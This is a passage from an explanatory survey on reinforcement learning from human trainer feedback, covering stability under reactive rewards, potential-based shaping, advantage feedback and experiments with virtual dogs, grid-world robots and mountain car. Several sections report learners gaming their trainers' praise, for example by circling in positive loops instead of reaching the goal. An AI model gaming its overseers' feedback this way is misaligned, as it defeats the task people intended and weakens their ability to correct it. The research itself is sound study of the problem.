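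No single forecast in this example is stable, but a random mixture of forecasts can be. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner has low regret, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the outcomes react. Regret is the learner's extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extends this approach to policies, with the learner drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Mandal makes no assumption about how sharply the rewards react to the policy. If only the rewards react, as with a human trainer, the gap shrinks to zero as training continues. If the transitions react, some gap can remain however long the learner trains.

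The guarantee may not hold for real trainers, though. Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for the current episode, not to the mixture as a whole. In the virtual-dog experiment, people judged the last run in light of the earlier ones. A trainer whose feedback on today's policy depends on yesterday's would violate the assumption.

### Why stable need not mean best

A policy can be the best response to the rewards it causes even though another policy would lead to higher rewards. Mandal and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions, a and b. If the learner takes a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and b gives 0.5 + εθ. With ε set to 0.2, the average rewards are as follows.

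| Policy | Reward for a | Reward for b | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a 25 percent of the time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

Always taking *b* is stable because *a* would give no higher reward. Taking *a* a quarter of the time gives a higher average reward but is not stable. The reward is then 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, so a learner that treated these values as fixed would stop taking *a*, and the reward for *b* would fall back to 0.5.

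A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the highest reward after the environment has reacted to it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes an algorithm that reaches such a policy under certain conditions, including a penalty that outweighs the environment's reaction. The algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy affect the total reward once the environment has reacted to them. Performative optimality is a sensible goal if the rewards measure something people want, such as shorter journeys, but it can be a bad one if the reward is a trainer's comment on current behavior.

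Under exact advantage feedback, every policy's feedback averages zero, so all policies, including the worst, would count as performatively optimal. A trainer who never punishes creates a harmful incentive. Suppose the learner takes the good action with probability p, and the trainer uses the state value, also p, as the baseline. The good action then receives feedback of 1 − p and the bad one receives 0, for an average of p(1 − p). This average is zero if the learner always takes the good action and highest when p is 1/2, so a learner that accounted for its effect on the trainer would take the bad action half the time.

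Always taking the good action is stable with this trainer, but only because both actions then earn 0. The learner neither gains nor loses reward by switching, so it can leave a stable policy, as happened in the two-action example.

Research on large populations suggests that the relative speed of two learning processes can determine where they settle. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (2020) presents a version of Q-learning for cases where each member's costs depend on the whole population's behavior. The algorithm uses one learning rate for the action values and another for an estimate of the population's behavior. If the population estimate changes more slowly than the action values, the algorithm finds an equilibrium in which no individual gains by changing alone, much like a stable policy. If the estimate changes faster, the algorithm finds the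 best solution for the population as a whole.

*Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for the full range of fixed learning rates, under conditions that include costs changing smoothly with the population. This makes it plausible that the right learning rates could also help with a human trainer, but it does not prove Shah and colleagues' conjecture. The population algorithm tracks the behavior that changes the costs, whereas ordinary Q-learning has no record of the trainer's baseline.

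### Evidence from human trainers

There is little direct evidence that human trainers cause endless switching. The closest case is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), where two of the researchers trained programs in the video game Minecraft. One of the programs, Deep TAMER, is a version of TAMER that uses a neural network. It got stuck alternating between turning left and turning right in a task that required walking around the edge of a room.

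Arumugam and colleagues attribute the loop to the timing of feedback. The program credited each signal to actions taken 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. The windows for successive signals therefore overlapped, so feedback meant for a turn in one direction could also affect the score for the other. This could happen even if the trainer's standards never changed. In some trials, Deep TAMER lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH, the researchers' neural-network version of COACH, had brief lapses too but usually recovered after a few updates.

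Other reports describe lapses without sustained switching, as with the TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a TAMER program playing a Mario game whose performance rose quickly and then fell. Performance could recover when the feedback from key presses varied in strength. But trainers sometimes had to make Mario unlearn running to the right so that he would stop or turn back, so something other than fading praise may have caused the drop.

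Clear cases may be scarce partly because trainers do punish mistakes. When Arumugam and colleagues trained Deep COACH to walk to a gold block, most of their feedback was criticism of wrong actions early in training, and they gave less feedback as the program improved. In the two-action example, a single punishment ends the switching. But these trainers were researchers who knew how the algorithms worked, and ordinary users may be more reluctant to criticize.

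## Why do learners circle for praise instead of finishing the task?

Trainers who are reluctant to criticize can cause another failure in learners that take future rewards into account. Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk along a corridor to a door. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the door and does nothing when the robot steps back. The robot can collect 1 point every two steps indefinitely by stepping forward and back. If it goes through the door, the task ends and it can't collect any more points.

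A positive loop is a path that returns to its starting state and whose recorded feedback adds up to more than zero. Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit. It can be as short as one step, as when a robot earns praise for walking into a wall and stays where it was.

### What a loop is worth

If a loop brings an average of r per step, a learner with discount factor γ that repeats it forever can expect about

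r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

The robot in the corridor averages 0.5 per step.

| Discount factor | Value of circling at 0.5 per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | No limit |

Knox and Stone show that a reward for success may not be enough, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the learner receives the reward only once. In their experiments, each key press was worth 1 point, so a trainer would need about 50 presses on the final step to make finishing as attractive as circling. At a discount factor of 1, no finite reward would be large enough.

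A loop can give positive reward overall but still less than the intended behavior would. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts only loops that give the learner more reward than the intended behavior does. If such a loop exists, a learner that maximizes its reward will not learn the intended behavior. It may still finish the task, though. If it has ten steps for a four-step route, it can go around a six-step loop first.

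Programmers first encountered this problem in rewards they had written themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. If such a program earns extra reward for riding toward the goal and loses nothing for riding away, it can keep collecting reward by riding in circles. Later, a program playing a racing game went around in circles instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. But human feedback can also reward going in circles, for two separate reasons.

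### Loops from generous praise

People often praise more than they criticize, even when the learner is doing badly. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER programs, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when a learner is usually at its worst.

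This habit can create a loop even if the trainer's standards never change. The trainer in the corridor always gives the same score to the same step, so a fixed reward function describes the feedback perfectly, but the robot still has an incentive to avoid the door.

A trainer can also create loops when their feedback isn't positive on average, because the learner chooses which steps to repeat. Ho and colleagues showed 39 people 24 virtual dogs, one after another, on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each dog took one step, and together they covered every possible move. Participants responded with a slider from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Their feedback averaged −0.03 over all moves, which was not reliably different from zero.

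The participants' feedback nevertheless made a loop rewarding overall. A dog that walked up the path, cut down through the garden and returned to the start would have earned an average of +1.20 over the six steps. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. They punished dogs for entering the garden, but not enough to cancel the praise for other steps on the route.

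Each dog was new to the participants, so they could not have been adjusting their standards to its progress. The experiment shows that people create loops even when their feedback doesn't depend on the policy. The participants also seemed to understand what the dog would want, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no feedback.

Sixteen participants rewarded dogs for staying on the path, even when the dogs walked away from the house. A dog could exploit this feedback by walking back and forth on the path without ever reaching the house. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task in their own words, so most probably knew where the dog was meant to go. They may have been teaching it to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the route.

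The type of reward made little difference. In a second version of the experiment, half of the 80 participants could give only physical feedback, such as shocks, rubs and biscuits, and the other half only praise or scolding. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group contained at least one loop, as did feedback from 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

### Loops from changing standards

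Loops can also appear when a program combines judgments from different stages of training, even if the trainer is never too generous and every judgment was the exact advantage when it was given.

Suppose each action always leads to the same next state and the discount factor is 1. The advantage of a step from state s to state s′ with true reward r is then

A = r + V(s′) − V(s)

A learner going around a loop enters each state as often as it leaves it. As long as the policy stays the same, each state's value is added as often as it is subtracted, so the values cancel. The total advantage around the loop therefore equals the total true reward, which is negative for a loop that wastes time. With a discount factor below 1, the values do not cancel completely, but the discounted advantages along an endless route add up to its true discounted reward minus the value of the starting state. That value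 is the same for every route from that state, so the ranking of routes does not change.

This is a case of a more general result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that programmers can add extra rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy if the extra reward for each move is the difference in a fixed function of the state, called a potential, before and after the move. They also proved that other kinds of extra reward can make a worse policy look best unless the programmer knows more about the environment. With advantage feedback, the state value serves as the potential, but it changes whenever the policy changes, so judgments from different times no longer share one potential.

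Suppose two rooms, X and Y, each have an exit, and the learner loses 1 point per step. Early in training, it takes five steps to leave X and one to leave Y, so V(X) is −5 and V(Y) is −1. Later, it has learned to leave X in one step but now takes five to leave Y, so the two values are swapped.

| Step | Advantage early | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | −1 − 1 + 5 = +3 | −1 − 5 + 1 = −5 |
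| Y to X | −1 − 5 + 1 = −5 | −1 − 1 + 5 = +3 |
| Whole loop | −2 | −2 |

At either stage, the two steps total −2, their true value. But suppose the trainer judged the step from X to Y early and the step from Y to X later. The program stores +3 for both, so each round trip appears to gain 6 points when it actually loses 2.

The learner does not have to forget anything for this to happen. The stored total is too high by the rise in V(X) between the two judgments minus the rise in V(Y). If V(X) had risen from −10 to −1 while V(Y) stayed at −5, the program would have stored +4 and +3, for a total of +7. It's enough for the learner to improve faster in one place than in another. Mixed judgments can also make a loop's total too low, but a learner that maximizes reward will be drawn to the loops whose totals are too high. (Errors in an estimated advantage can create false loops too.)

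The two causes differ in how long a loop is likely to last. If old judgments lead the learner to go back and forth between X and Y while the trainer is still watching, new judgments replace them and the false gain shrinks. If the trainer is generous, the loop is likely to last longer because the trainer repeats the same praise on every lap. Once training ends and the program only plans from its stored scores, nothing corrects either loop.

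The causes also differ in how far ahead the learner has to look. In the corridor, a myopic robot walks straight to the door because a step forward always scores higher than a step back. But a myopic learner could get stuck moving between X and Y. Leaving Y was already a habit when the trainer judged it early in training, so its advantage was 0. Leaving X was a habit by the time the trainer judged it later, so its advantage was also 0. If those are the stored scores, the +3 for changing rooms is the highest score in both rooms.

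### What happens with feedback from real trainers

Knox and Stone first described positive circuits in human feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and they extended the work in their 2014 article. They began with mountain car, a task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. They fitted 19 reward models, which predict a trainer's feedback for any state and action, to the feedback that 19 people had given TAMER programs. They then used each model as a fixed reward for a new learner, which made 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended when the car reached the top or after 400 steps.

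At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in its last 500 attempts. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 had the same result. All 19 learners collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, and many did well on the task before their performance collapsed, so they had not simply failed to learn. The researchers watched five of the learners, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

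The people in that experiment had trained a myopic program and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead, so Knox and Stone ran a live version in their water-finding grid world. The grid had 30 cells, and the shortest route to the water took 19 steps. Each of the 42 people trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

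Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than those with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the water had also received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than every robot that reached it. This makes sense if generous praise gives the robot a reason to stay away from the goal, but would be odd if praise simply reflected good performance.

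After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive loop. All seven without a loop came from trainers who had given less than 0.63 points of praise for each point of criticism. But half of the trainers who mostly criticized also created a loop. A few well-praised steps in the wrong places are enough to create one. Some loops may also have come from combining early and late judgments, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

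### Do trainers stop praising a learner that exploits them?

A trainer can remove a loop by giving less praise for the steps along it. Trainers might do this without deliberate effort as their standards rise. Ho and colleagues tested whether people's praise fades enough by having 37 people each train one virtual dog for eight game days. The dog followed a script regardless of feedback. It improved over five days, performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the six-step loop through the garden on the eighth. The loop still received an average of +0.67, and its total was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

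Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 41 people and seven perfect days in a row. The loop averaged +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. The same habit that can cause unlearning had made the loop less rewarding.

But participants still praised correct steps along the path, giving them an average of about +0.43 on the day of the loop. An exact advantage would have been close to zero after a week of perfect behavior. The participants understood the dog's progress, since their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability over the days when it was improving. The dog walked only the six-step loop, so shorter loops may still have earned positive total feedback.

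In these two experiments, the dog was not trying to collect praise. Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Participants trained a learner for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Four of the six types of learner maximized reward, and the other two treated praise and punishment as signs of whether an action was correct. The learners were dogs in two of the experiments, taking random steps 20 percent of the time in one and never in the other. In the last experiment, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

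The researchers had used simulated trainers to check that the reward-maximizing learners could learn the task. These trainers gave a large reward only for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backward along the path. All the learners eventually learned the route.

The human trainers were much less successful. They taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but the learners that maximized reward often stayed there collecting praise instead of going on to the house. The learners that treated feedback as a sign of correctness did far better in all three experiments.

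Participants did not respond by praising the correct steps less. In all three experiments, they gave reward-maximizing learners about as much praise, on average, for correct steps along the route as they gave the others. Where the researchers did find differences, praise was higher when it should have been lower. In the first experiment, learners that planned with a map of the grid received more praise than those that relied on trial and error. In the second, trainers gave reward-maximizing dogs more praise for the steps closest to the house.

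The learners that were better at maximizing reward tended to be harder to train. Participants had less success with the planners than with the trial-and-error learners, which sometimes did the right thing only because they hadn't found a loop that earned more reward. Knox and Stone found something similar in a version of the grid world with a black pit close to the start. When reaching either the pit or the water ended the episode, a robot that planned less thoroughly was more likely to reach the water ten times than one that planned across the whole grid (p = 0.04). They suspect that the weaker planner missed some loops.

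The trainers may have been more adaptable than the learners, but their mix of praise and criticism doesn't prove it. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer in the first grid-world experiment gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more criticism. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, noticed that it responded only to the punishment key. Because the researchers assigned trainers at random, the robots' behavior probably caused the difference in feedback. But a robot that circles makes more mistakes for the trainer to criticize, so the balance can change even if the trainer still praises every correct step.

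Ho and colleagues' comparison covers only praise for correct steps. A trainer could also stop a loop from yielding a net reward by punishing the return trip more severely, but the researchers did not test whether participants tried this. If participants did, it was not enough to teach most of the reward-maximizing learners in ten game days. More practice might help, although the researchers note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive loops by mistake.

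### Two remedies that do not work well

A trainer could avoid positive loops by giving only criticism. The learner would then lose points at every step and try to end the episode as soon as possible. This works if every ending is a success, but in the grid with the pit, the quickest way to end the episode is to fall in. Knox and Stone reject the method because it would take away the trainer's power to decide which endings are good.

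How large a reward at the goal must be to outweigh circling depends on the discount factor and the highest-reward loop, and an ordinary trainer knows neither. A person who gives the robot a generous reward for finding the water may still be offering much less than the 50 points expected from circling.

### Looking less far ahead

A myopic learner has no incentive to follow a loop to earn later praise. Knox and Stone point out that earlier researchers had already been moving toward myopic learning, apparently without explaining why. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but most earlier systems that learned from human reward used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One system used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later counted only about 13 percent as much as an immediate one.

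The drawback of myopic learning is that the trainer has to teach every step. A far-sighted learner can use a reward at the goal to work out a route, and can find a new route if something blocks the old one. A myopic learner learns only which action the trainer liked in each state, so it has nothing to guide it where the trainer gave no feedback. It can still get stuck if its scores are out of date, as the two-room example shows.

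### Making the goal a new beginning

Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps the learner far-sighted but makes the task continuing. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start and continues to collect reward, so finishing no longer stops it from getting more praise.

Suppose a learner starts ten steps from the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. One trainer gives +1 only for steps toward the goal, and another gives +1 for any step on the path. The table compares the value of walking to the goal with that of pacing back and forth.

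| Trainer praises | Task | Walk to the goal | Pace back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps toward the goal | Ends at the goal | 9.6 | 50.3 |
| Steps toward the goal | Continues | 100 | 50.3 |
| Any step on the path | Ends at the goal | 9.6 | 100 |
| Any step on the path | Continues | 100 | 100 |

If the trainer praises only progress, making the task continuing solves the problem. Circling still earns positive reward, but repeated trips to the goal now earn twice as much. Adding the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of every policy by c / (1 − γ), so it doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, adding a positive c favors policies that take longer.

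The remedy does not help if the trainer praises every step on the path equally, because pacing then brings as much reward as finishing. Many of Ho and colleagues' participants gave feedback close to this pattern. The remedy also does not remove false loops like the one between the two rooms, which can give more reward per step than any real route.

In the grid world, though, the continuing task worked well. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 trainers. Success was about the same at all discount factors below 1, and the share of robots that reached the water five times was highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted learner with live human reward. At discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism, as one would expect.

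The far-sighted robots had learned more than a fixed route. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the water five times and started them from each of ten cells off the shortest path. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots found the water from all ten. However, these robots may have visited different cells during training, which could explain some of their advantage over robots with lower discount factors.

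In another test, the researchers blocked the shortest path two cells before the water. Of the robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and 1 of 12 at 1. None of the myopic robots, which had discount factors below 0.9, found another way.

In the grid with the pit, robots that planned across the whole grid were also far more likely to reach the water ten times when the task continued than when it ended at the water or the pit (p < 0.0001). The two groups had 15 and 16 trainers.

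### When the learner cannot plan across the whole task

These results depended on a task small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times between steps. This is impractical in most larger tasks, so learners usually concentrate on states near their current position. Knox and Stone tested this approach with robots that simulated routes of up to 40 steps from their current cell. In the continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, the median robot first reached the water after 250 steps, compared with 70 for robots that planned across the whole grid.

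The continuing version of the task no longer gave a clear benefit. On the main measures of success, these robots did about as well when the task ended at the water. Robots in the continuing task may have been less likely to relapse after finding the shortest route (4 of 11 relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 when the task ended at the water), but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

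Knox and Stone suspect that generous praise was again responsible. The robot started with a value of 0 for every cell. Praise raised the values of the cells it had visited above those of the cells it had not, so it stayed near them. Because it never reached the cells near the water, the trainer could not praise it there, and the robot could not learn whether the water was the most rewarding place on the grid.

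Making the task continuing worked better in mountain car. With the same 19 reward models as before, it improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. These models came from complete trips to the top of the hill, so they already contained the praise that people had given near the goal. Even so, performance dropped sharply at discount factors above 0.9. Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic learning for practical use until researchers solve the problem of local planning.

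One possible solution is to start with higher estimates for unvisited states so that the learner explores more. Knox and Stone warn that too much exploration would frustrate trainers, because the robot would keep trying actions they had already criticized. In Ho and colleagues' two experiments with responsive dogs, people had less success with reward-maximizing learners that started with optimistic estimates than with ones that started at zero. The task ended at the house, and the extra exploration helped the dogs find the loops.

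## When is it harmless to treat such feedback as a reward?

A program can safely treat a trainer's judgments as a reward if the trainer judges every action against the same policy. By maximizing those judgments over the long run, the program can end up with the best policy for the real task, even if the policy used for comparison is a bad one.

### Why a fixed baseline cancels out

Suppose researchers freeze the learner's policy while the trainer judges its actions. For an action that leads from state s to a next state s′, the advantage is

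A(s, a) = average of [r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

Here r is the true reward, V is the state value of the frozen policy, and the average is over the states the action might lead to. This is the formula from the two-room example with a discount factor added. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) also interprets it as reward shaping with the state value as the potential.

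Since V is fixed, the shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by V(s). Ng and colleagues' result holds for all policies, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the feedback is also nearly optimal for the task. Subtracting V(s) leaves the new policy's gain over the frozen one. Kakade and Langford published this identity in 2002, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof.

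For example, a robot at a junction can take 4 points and stop, or go on to a second room for no points. In the second room, it can take 10 points or leave with nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The frozen policy takes the 4 points at the junction and would leave the second room with nothing, so the state values are 4 for the junction and 0 for the second room.

| Action | True reward | Advantage |
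|---|---|---|
| Junction: take 4 points | 4 | 0 |
| Junction: go on | 0 | −4 |
| Second room: take 10 points | 10 | +10 |
| Second room: leave | 0 | 0 |

A far-sighted learner that adds up these advantages gets 0 for taking the 4 points, and −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 for going on and taking the 10. The true values are 4 and 9. Both totals are too low by 4, so the learner still makes the right choice.

At the junction, a myopic learner compares advantages of 0 and −4 and takes the 4 points. It has improved on the frozen policy only in the second room, which it never enters. Picking the action with the highest advantage in every state is one step of policy improvement, which never makes the policy worse but may leave it far from the best. If the trainer then judged the new policy from scratch, the second room would be worth 10, going on would have an advantage of +5, and the myopic learner would go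 on. The myopic learner needs fresh judgments after each improvement, whereas the far-sighted learner can work everything out from the first set. With generous trainers, myopic learners did better, because looking far ahead made learners circle for praise.

The trainer doesn't need to know the true state values. Any potential works, so if the trainer overrates a state, the error cancels as long as it is the same when the learner enters and when it leaves. This is true only for a far-sighted learner. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied learners that rely on estimates of the best policy's state values. If the estimates are perfect, looking one step ahead is enough. If they are off by ε, a learner that looks one step ahead can lose about γε / (1 − γ), which is nine times ε at a discount factor of 0.9. Looking k steps ahead reduces the possible loss to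 about γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ), or roughly half of ε for ten steps. Both figures leave out a constant factor.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, in Q-learning, adding the shaping term to the reward has the same effect as using the potential as the initial action values. Learning can therefore correct a poor potential as it would any poor first guess, but not a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

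### What has to hold

For the feedback to be harmless as a reward, the trainer must judge every action against the same policy. Suppose the trainer gives −4 for going on to the second room, and the robot then learns to take the 10 points there. Once this is a habit, taking the 10 points has an advantage of 0, so the trainer scores it 0. If the program keeps only the latest score for each action, the route through the second room now totals −4, and the robot goes back to taking the 4 points. This happens even though every judgment was exact when the trainer gave it and no loop was involved.

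Designers of shaping rewards sometimes let the potential change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that a changing potential still preserves the best policy. In that proof, the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the same one that was added when it entered, so the terms cancel. The judgments in a table of old and new feedback are not matched in this way, so they need not cancel.

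Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, came closer to a trainer with rising standards. Their potential is the learner's current estimate of the state value, multiplied by a constant η. For positive η, they prove convergence only when η is below (1 − γ) / (1 + γ), or about 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.9. Exact advantage feedback would correspond roughly to an η of 1. The proven limit may be stricter than necessary, since an η of about 2 worked best overall in their tests on 40 Atari games. But their program recomputes the shaping term at each update, which a program that stores a person's old judgments cannot do.

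Another condition is that the trainer judges every action in every state, including actions the frozen policy never takes. A program that records 0 for unjudged actions treats them as average. If the frozen policy is already the best one, no action has a positive advantage, so an unjudged step into a pit scores the same as the best action.

The learner's discount factor also has to match the one behind the trainer's judgments. If the trainer's factor γ differs from the learner's factor δ, the state values don't fully cancel, and the learner receives an extra (γ − δ)V(s′) at each step. This term draws the learner toward states that were valuable under the frozen policy if δ is below γ, and away from them if δ is above γ. A myopic learner is the extreme case, with δ = 0. At the junction, the robot goes on only if δ is above 0.4. Trainers don't report a discount factor, so it can only be guessed.

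Shaping can also change which behavior a learner prefers when episodes end in states with nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that after N steps the shaping terms leave behind γᴺ times the potential of the final state. In one example, a learner with a discount factor above about 0.1 picks a worthless ending with a potential of 1,000 over an ending worth 100 points with a potential of 10. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves this. Exact advantages do so automatically at a real ending, because no reward follows it. But if a program cuts episodes off after a fixed time, the trainer may still give credit for a promising final position. The learner then has a reason to be in such a position when time runs out, whether or not it has earned any reward.

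The scale of the feedback matters less. Doubling every judgment does not change which policy is best, but softening only the criticism does, because the positive and negative feedback no longer cancel.

### Judging against the best policy

A trainer could also compare each action with the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. This baseline would stay fixed as the learner improved. The resulting score is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones.

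In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest that people use something like the optimal advantage when they choose between two short recordings of behavior. Most programs that learn from such choices use a model in which people favor the recording with the higher total reward. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and one recording shows two steps toward a goal while the other shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But each step away costs 1 point and adds another step to the way back, so the optimal advantages total −4 for the second recording and 0 for the first. A model based on optimal advantages predicts that people will choose the first recording about 98 percent of the time. This model predicted people's actual choices in a grid-world task better than the usual one did.

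If people do choose this way, a program that uses the usual model will learn the optimal advantage and treat it as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is harmless if the program learns the function exactly. No action scores above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0. The best action in every state scores 0, so the program can reach that total by always taking the best action. Maximizing the scores therefore leads to the same policies as maximizing the true reward.

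The proof also explains why the learner's discount factor doesn't matter. The best total from the next state is always 0, and discounting 0 doesn't change it. Going on at the junction and taking the 10 points in the second room both have an optimal advantage of 0, while taking the 4 points has −5 and leaving the second room with nothing has −10. Myopic and far-sighted learners therefore both take the 10 points. The trainer's discount factor still matters, because with a factor of 0.3 the 10 points would be worth only 3 at the junction, and the trainer would favor the 4.

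Ng and colleagues had suggested that using the best policy's state value as a potential would make learning easy. Knox and colleagues show that shaping with this potential turns the reward into the optimal advantage. In their tests on 100 grid worlds, Q-learning was slowest with the true reward, faster with an optimal advantage learned from 100,000 simulated choices, and fastest with the exact one (p < 0.00003 for both differences). When the optimal advantage is the reward, the immediate reward already shows which action is best, so the learner doesn't have to discover distant consequences. However, the researchers had tuned Q-learning's settings on ten of the learned advantage functions, which may have exaggerated the speedup over the true reward. A program that has the optimal advantage also doesn't need Q-learning, since it can pick the action with the highest value.

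This result does not cover a program that learns from a trainer whose standards rise with the learner. Unlike the optimal advantage, which is a fixed function of the state and action, the advantage over a changing policy shifts as the policy does. At the fork, the detour's optimal advantage is always −5, but a trainer who judges it against the learner's current behavior gives it +2 early on and −4 later. A trainer who used optimal advantages would also never praise anything, because the highest possible score is 0. The people who rewarded an improving virtual dog for a roundabout step were therefore clearly not using optimal advantages.

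### When the learned scores are slightly wrong

A learned function is only an approximation, and choices between recordings don't fully determine it. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step raises the totals of two equally long recordings by the same amount, so the predicted choice stays the same. The data therefore can't determine whether the best action should score 0, 0.1 or −0.1.

As with generous praise, a small constant added to every reward matters to a far-sighted learner. At a discount factor of 0.999, adding 0.1 per step makes carrying on forever worth 100 points more, and subtracting 0.1 makes it worth 100 points less. A learner that picks the highest-scoring action in each state is unaffected, because adding the same number to every action's score doesn't change their order.

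Knox and colleagues compared these two kinds of learner in 90 grids, none larger than five cells by two. The best policy eventually ended the task in 60 grids and continued forever in the other 30. They varied the number of simulated choices from 10 to 1,000, used recordings of one or two steps, and generated the choices with or without noise. The two learners performed differently in only 75 of the resulting 1,080 runs.

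Which learner did better depended on the total score of the highest-scoring loop. If that total is positive, the far-sighted learner never ends the task, for the same reason that robots circled for praise. This hurts in a task that should end but can help in one that should continue. If the total is negative, the far-sighted learner always ends the task, which can help in a task that should end but hurts in one that should continue. This rule correctly predicted which learner did better in 73 of the 75 runs. In the other two, both learners were close to optimal.

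The researchers seem to have tested the rule on the same grids that suggested it, but the rule also follows from the arithmetic of loops, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. The low number of differences is less reassuring, because the grids were tiny and the simulated choices followed the optimal advantage by design. The researchers also don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative in a learned function, so a designer can't tell in advance which way the learner will be biased.

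One way to remove the bias is to shift the scores in each state so that the highest is 0. This eliminated every difference between the two learners in the 90 grids. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because the shift could change the best policy if people had in fact chosen by total reward. A designer who was certain that people had not chosen that way could instead pick the action with the highest score.

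They suggest adding idle steps after a task ends. If a task ends after the first step of a three-step recording, the learner spends the other two steps in the end state, and each scores exactly 0. An unwanted 0.1 per step then adds 0.1 to this recording but 0.3 to one that doesn't end. This difference changes the predicted choice between the two recordings, so the data can correct the error. In 30 larger grids, the idle steps moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The far-sighted learner did poorly without idle steps, but with them it came much closer to the performance of the learner that picked the highest score. Some bias toward or against ending the task remained, and they warn that such bias is still common.

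Giving every episode the same length would also work, since a constant added to the reward at each step would then add the same total to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers so often use fixed-length episodes.

### A prosthetic arm trained with praise

Some programs have successfully maximized live human feedback over more than one step. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) trained a controller for a simulated prosthetic arm with an elbow and a wrist. Such arms respond to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. The researchers recorded these signals from an able-bodied person who repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back one arm.

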